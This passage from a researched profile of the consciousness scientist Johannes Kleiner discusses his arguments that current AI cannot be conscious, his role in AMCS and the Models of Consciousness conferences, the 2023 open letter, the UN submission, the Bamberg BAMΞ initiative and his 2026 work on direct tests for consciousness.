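3. Suppose c* were a program. Anything that can perform a program can perform the operations that make it up. The animal can't perform those operations, but by step 1 it can perform c*. So c* isn't a program.
4. Programmers can write every Turing computation (one that a Turing machine can carry out) as a program. So c* isn't a Turing computation.
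5. Every immortal computation is a Turing computation. So c* is mortal.

Kleiner's claim is about the kind of process consciousness is. He isn't claiming that brains can solve problems that computers can't. He distinguishes a computation from the mathematical function it computes, and two different computations can give the same answers to every question.

Step 2 is hard to deny, since it requires only one conscious animal that nobody could program. Step 3 is the weak point. A mechanical adding machine and a laptop program can both add 2 and 3, but the adding machine can't run the laptop's instructions. If the two perform the same computation, step 3 is false. Kleiner could say that they compute the same function by different computations. But that assumes systems with different basic operations can't share a computation, and functionalists typically think they can. *Testing the Machine Consciousness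 Hypothesis* (2025) describes multiple realizability, the idea that very different physical systems can have the same mental state, as a "cornerstone of functionalism". A functionalist could reasonably say that c* is a pattern that an animal and a computer can both have, even though they build it from different operations.

The meaning of "mortal" is also a problem. In a note, Kleiner says Hinton could mean either an ordinary Turing computation whose details an outside programmer doesn't know, or a computation that goes beyond Turing computation. He presents both readings as compatible with his definition, but the proof seems to require the second. He assumes that all Turing computations are programs, that all programs are immortal, and that all immortal computations are Turing computations. These assumptions make the three classes identical, so no mortal computation can be a Turing computation.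 Hinton's examples of unknown wiring don't obviously show that non-Turing computation exists.

Kleiner acknowledges that even if the proof works, it doesn't settle whether AI can be conscious. An immortal computation might be able to *realise* a mortal one, in which case a conventional computer could be conscious. Nobody has an account of mortal computation good enough to determine whether it can. He therefore calls the result "initial reason to believe" that no current or near-future AI can be conscious. In his thesis, he makes the stronger claim that such systems "could not be conscious" if computational functionalism is true.

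The two arguments need very different assumptions. The theorem about chips assumes that consciousness changes how a system evolves, which fits interactive dualism and strong emergence. The argument about mortal computation assumes that consciousness is a computation, but makes no assumption about whether it changes any physics. Many people who reject one assumption will accept the other, so together the arguments challenge more believers in conscious AI than either does alone. Someone who rejects both assumptions can ignore both results. Chalmers's dualism, for example, doesn't identify consciousness with a computation, and Kleiner and Ludwig put it among the views on which consciousness isn't dynamically relevant.

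### What he has said since

Kleiner doesn't think that artificial consciousness is impossible in general. In a Paris talk on 31 May, apparently in 2024, he discussed whether people could understand the experiences of artificial systems. The announcement from ai-phi, *Towards Artificial Phenomenology*, mentions "the postbiotic conscious systems of the future". In his thesis, he limits both arguments to contemporary and near-future systems. He notes that the chip industry is already working on analogue computing, to which the arguments might not apply. In a book chapter that Bamberg released in September 2025, he allows that consciousness might exist only in biological systems, or that artificial systems might have it in an entirely different way.

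He is also sceptical of asking language models whether they are conscious. He points out in the thesis that their training data includes a lot of writing about consciousness, so with suitable fine-tuning and prompting a model could report experiences whether or not it had any. This argument doesn't depend on either theorem and is probably his least controversial on the subject. He wants better tests, and in 2026 he was an invited speaker on them in a research programme at his university. The programme's page, BAMΞ's *AI Consciousness Sprint*, still lists whether a Turing computation can support consciousness as an open question.

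## Which organisations has he helped to build, and what is his role now?

Kleiner has helped to organise a community of researchers, which would be needed to develop better tests for consciousness. He led the work on the first Models of Consciousness conference in 2019, later chaired the board of the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science (AMCS), and is a founding member of a research initiative at the University of Bamberg.

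### AMCS and its conferences

AMCS is an international association of scientists and philosophers who work on mathematical questions about consciousness. Its constitution dates from 8 January 2021. According to AMCS, it was formed because a growing number of researchers expected mathematics to matter for understanding consciousness, and because their conferences, online seminars and special journal issues needed bringing together. It presents mathematics as a complement to other approaches. Its goals include connecting researchers, raising money, working with people who want to set up research centres, and helping members to avoid and resolve personal conflicts. The constitution also has an environmental clause, under which participants at the 2022 and 2023 conferences paid €10,817 to offset about 470 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

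AMCS doesn't name its founders on its website, and no public source seems to call Kleiner one of them. He may well be a founder, since he was already organising the field in 2019 and was chairing the AMCS board by 2023, but this is a guess.

His role in the first conference, held at Oxford's Mathematical Institute from 9 to 12 September 2019, is much better documented. In the programme booklet, the University of Oxford's *Models of Consciousness* (2019), the advisory board thanks all the organisers and gives "particular thanks" to Kleiner for leading the work. He also sent the announcement, *Conference Models of Consciousness, Mathematical Institute, University of Oxford*, on the organisers' behalf from his address at the Hanover physics institute. The other five members of the conference team were Jonathan Mason and Yakov Kremnitzer of Oxford's Mathematical Institute, the physicist Ian Durham,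 Robert Prentner, and Robin Lorenz, then a doctoral student in computer science. Mason and Lorenz later served with Kleiner on the AMCS board.

The conference team wrote in the booklet that people had mostly pursued mathematical models of consciousness in isolation and outside the academic mainstream, and they wanted to change this. The 37 talks covered a wide range of views. The physicist Roger Penrose used examples from chess and mathematics to argue that conscious understanding is not computation. Adam Barrett argued that researchers should reject the current strong version of IIT, because its measure Φ isn't well defined, but keep a weaker version as a guide to what the brain processes behind consciousness must be like. Sean Tull presented the generalised form of IIT that he and Kleiner went on to publish.

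The series then went to Stanford in 2022, back to Oxford in 2023, to Bamberg in 2024 and to Sapporo in Japan in 2025. The numbering implies a second conference between 2019 and 2022, which BAMΞ, the Bamberg initiative, omits from its history of the series. AI consciousness was a core theme in Bamberg, according to *Nihat Ay is giving an invited talk at "Models of Consciousness 2024"* (2024), a notice from Hamburg's technical university (TUHH).

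AMCS scheduled the seventh conference for 12 to 16 October 2026 at the University of Copenhagen, again with AI among the themes. In the announcement, *Models of Consciousness 2026*, the organisers took the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics as their inspiration and proposed collaborative work "towards a methodological and conceptual consensus", an ambitious aim for a field with dozens of competing theories. The call for talks, *Models of Consciousness conference (MoC7) 2026*, lists Kleiner, Mason, Durham and Prentner on the organising committee and Kremnitzer on the scientific advisory board. These five were among the six people behind the 2019 conference.

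Kleiner was chair of the AMCS board in April 2023. The undated Pari Center biography lists him as a current board member. It must have been written after September 2023, because it describes his year as a visitor in Oxford as over. It's unclear whether he is still on the board. His place on the Copenhagen conference committee shows that he still works with AMCS, but not that he holds office there.

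### The open letter on AI

AMCS published its best-known public statement, the open letter *The Responsible Development of AI Agenda Needs to Include Consciousness Research*, on 26 April 2023, while Kleiner was board chair. The letter asked technology companies, scientists and society in general to take seriously the need to speed up research on consciousness. It followed the March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which called on AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The AMCS letter took no position on a pause and did not name a sum of money or a particular policy.

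AMCS argued that it was "no longer in the realm of science fiction" to imagine AI systems with feelings or even human-level consciousness. It said that conscious AI would raise legal and political questions, as well as moral ones about how to treat it, so society needed to know whether and how AI could become conscious. AMCS added that science would need experiments, as well as formal and mathematical tools that apply to artificial systems. Kleiner makes the same case for mathematics in his own work.

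Some of the supporting claims are weaker. AMCS cited evidence that language models have "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe, but passing a test of this ability doesn't show that a system experiences anything. Kleiner is also wary of drawing conclusions about consciousness from what language models write.

AMCS also predicted that conscious AI would probably gain capabilities beyond what even its developers expect. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem that Kleiner and Tim Ludwig posted the same month. Consciousness can give a system new abilities only if it affects what the system does, and they argue that it can't do this on an ordinary computer chip. Kleiner could still sign the letter without contradicting himself, since the theorem is conditional. But AMCS supported the prediction only by saying that AI systems had already shown unexpected abilities,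 which is not evidence about consciousness.

More than 150 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Manuel Blum, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and the consciousness researchers Anil Seth, Karl Friston, Liad Mudrik and Michael Graziano. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had published the letter calling for a pause, also signed. So people who disagreed about a pause, or about which theory of consciousness is right, could support this request. That was probably easier because AMCS asked for so little. AMCS was also asking for more research of the kind many of the signatories do, though they may still be right that it's needed.

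The letter got press coverage, including from Fox News and Forbes. The BBC's *AI creators must study consciousness, experts warn* noted that most experts thought AI was nowhere near human-level consciousness. It also mentioned Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google had fired the year before after he claimed that one of its language models was sentient.

### The submission to the United Nations

Five months later, AMCS made a similar request to the United Nations, which had invited papers on the global governance of AI. The president, board chair and vice chair of AMCS submitted its paper on 28 September 2023. Kleiner was presumably one of them, since he had been board chair in April, but AMCS doesn't name them in its announcement.

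The three officers argued that consciousness matters for AI governance under seven headings: safety, ethics, regulation, legislation, analysis, public perception and social unrest, and opportunities and choices. They stressed that scientists don't know whether any AI systems are or will be conscious, and called for urgent research into where the boundary lies between conscious and unconscious systems. Above all, they recommended that global AI governance include initiatives to accelerate consciousness research. They were more explicit about money than AMCS had been in the letter, writing that AI received so much more funding that moving a very small part of the world's research budgets would transform consciousness science. They also proposed that AMCS and the older Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness act as advisers.

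*Nature* covered the submission. One question its report raises is whether people should be allowed to switch off a conscious AI system after using it. Mason, who co-wrote the submission, told *Nature* that such concerns had been mostly absent from recent discussions of AI safety, including the British government's AI Safety Summit.

It is hard to show that the submission changed anything. On 2 October 2023, the UN technology envoy's office confirmed that the paper would serve as "foundational material" for the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. But the paper was a response to an open call, and the office may have told other contributors the same thing. The advisory body released its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), on 19 September 2024, according to the UN (2024). The report made seven recommendations, including an international scientific panel on AI, a global fund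 and an AI office within the UN Secretariat. None of the seven has consciousness in its title. The scientific panel could in principle take up the subject, but this would fall short of the dedicated support that AMCS had asked for.

### Bamberg and BAMΞ

Kleiner became a postdoc at the University of Bamberg's Institute for Psychology in 2023, while working on his second doctorate in Munich. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, listed the post as part-time in mid-2024. The Models of Consciousness conference was held in Bamberg that autumn, and a year later the university approved the Bamberg Mathematical Consciousness Science Initiative (BAMΞ) as a permanent base for the subject.

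The University of Bamberg (2025) announced BAMΞ on 28 September 2025. It named Kleiner and Claus Carstensen, the dean of the Faculty of Human Sciences and Education, among the founding members. Bamberg described itself as the first university with a hub specifically for mathematical approaches to consciousness, though others, including New York University, Sussex and Monash, already had centres for consciousness research. It isn't clear whether Kleiner also has a formal title in BAMΞ, such as director.

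The advisory board includes the philosopher David Chalmers and the neuroscientist Anil Seth. At the launch, the university also named Lucia Melloni, a neuroscientist, and Lenore Blum, who was president of AMCS when Kleiner chaired its board. Stephan Hartmann, who supervised Kleiner's second thesis, and Stephan Sellmaier, who reviewed it, are also advisers. BAMΞ says that appointment alone doesn't make advisers and associated researchers members of the university. BAMΞ seems to work mainly through events and visits, and many of the people involved have jobs elsewhere.

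BAMΞ organises its research in "sprints", each on one open question, with workshops, invited talks, discussions and residencies for visiting researchers. According to BAMΞ's *Research Activities*, a sprint typically lasts two months. The first sprint was on mathematical phenomenology, which applies formal tools to the study of experience from the first-person point of view. It ran longer, from October to December 2025, and resumed in March 2026 for a week-long cabin retreat organised with the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science.

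BAMΞ reported close to 500 registered participants over the sprint's four workshops. This is a lot for such a specialised subject, although people could join most events online and some who registered may not have attended. Speakers at BAMΞ have included Larissa Albantakis, who works on IIT, and Tim Ludwig, who has since moved to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The organisers have also invited people who disagree with them, such as the philosopher Matthias Michel, whose talk was subtitled "Why Most of Consciousness Science is Probably Wrong".

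The next sprint was on measurement. Kleiner gave a talk at BAMΞ on what representational measurement theory means for consciousness. On this theory, measuring things means assigning them numbers whose relations mirror the relations between the things. For example, a longer rod gets a larger number, and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their numbers. For consciousness, the question is whether experiences have relations that would justify such numbers, which is close to what he and Ludwig had asked about distances between colours.

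### The 2026 talk on direct tests

BAMΞ planned its AI consciousness sprint for roughly mid-April to mid-June 2026. As part of the sprint, it ran a workshop with Ghent University from 8 to 10 June on "C-tests", empirical methods for detecting consciousness in different kinds of beings and systems. A C-test doesn't have to rely on a theory of consciousness. The organisers saw this as an advantage, because they thought no existing theory was secure enough to decide the hard cases.

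Kleiner spoke on the last day of BAMΞ's *C-Tests Workshop*. In his abstract, he argues that the main limitation of existing tests is that they are indirect. They detect some function, behaviour or brain state, and researchers must already know how it relates to consciousness before they can conclude anything.

In one test for infants, for instance, researchers play a pattern of sounds, break it, and look for a brain response that in adults accompanies consciously noticing the break. The same response in a baby is evidence of consciousness only if it accompanies consciousness in babies too. The test can't establish that, so researchers have to rely on earlier experiments, arguments or theories, and the result is only as certain as those are.

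Kleiner proposes a way to construct tests that don't depend on a known relation of this kind. Researchers would also measure "covariates" of the test, other variables that go along with it, and wouldn't need to know how these correlate with consciousness either. He suggests the method might improve existing tests, and uses infant consciousness as a theoretical example. He says the result rests on mathematical facts similar to those behind evaluation research in psychology, which studies whether things like therapies and training programmes work.

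If this is right, it would be significant because it would avoid a problem that affects nearly every proposed test. Melloni described the same problem in her talk earlier that day. She argued that nobody has an independent way to calibrate a test outside adult humans, and that a test with consistent results might still be measuring some capacity that merely accompanies consciousness.

The abstract doesn't include the mathematics, so it's hard to judge whether Kleiner's method succeeds. The comparison with evaluation research raises an obvious worry. Someone evaluating a therapy normally knows which patients received it, and can use covariates such as age to correct for other differences between the groups, but nobody knows in advance which infants or AI systems are conscious. A direct test would have to infer this, presumably from assumptions about how the covariates behave, and those assumptions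 might be as hard to defend as the correlations they replace.

AI is probably also a harder case than infants. Babies have human brains and grow into people who can report their experiences, so researchers have some reason to expect what they know about adults to apply to babies, and much less reason to expect it to apply to a language model. Megan Peters, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out in her own talk at the workshop that consciousness science has built its tests on humans, and that its findings may not generalise to systems as different as AI.

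### His posts in late 2026

Kleiner's main post appears to be at the University of Bamberg, which lists him as a postdoctoral researcher. He continues to work with BAMΞ there.

His connection with the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy has probably ended. The University of Bamberg still listed the center as his second affiliation when the university launched BAMΞ in September 2025. But GSN, his graduate school at LMU, now lists him as an alumnus, and his entry for the June 2026 workshop gives only the Institute for Psychology at Bamberg. Neither he nor LMU seems to have announced an end date. It is also unclear whether he is still a visiting scholar at New York University.
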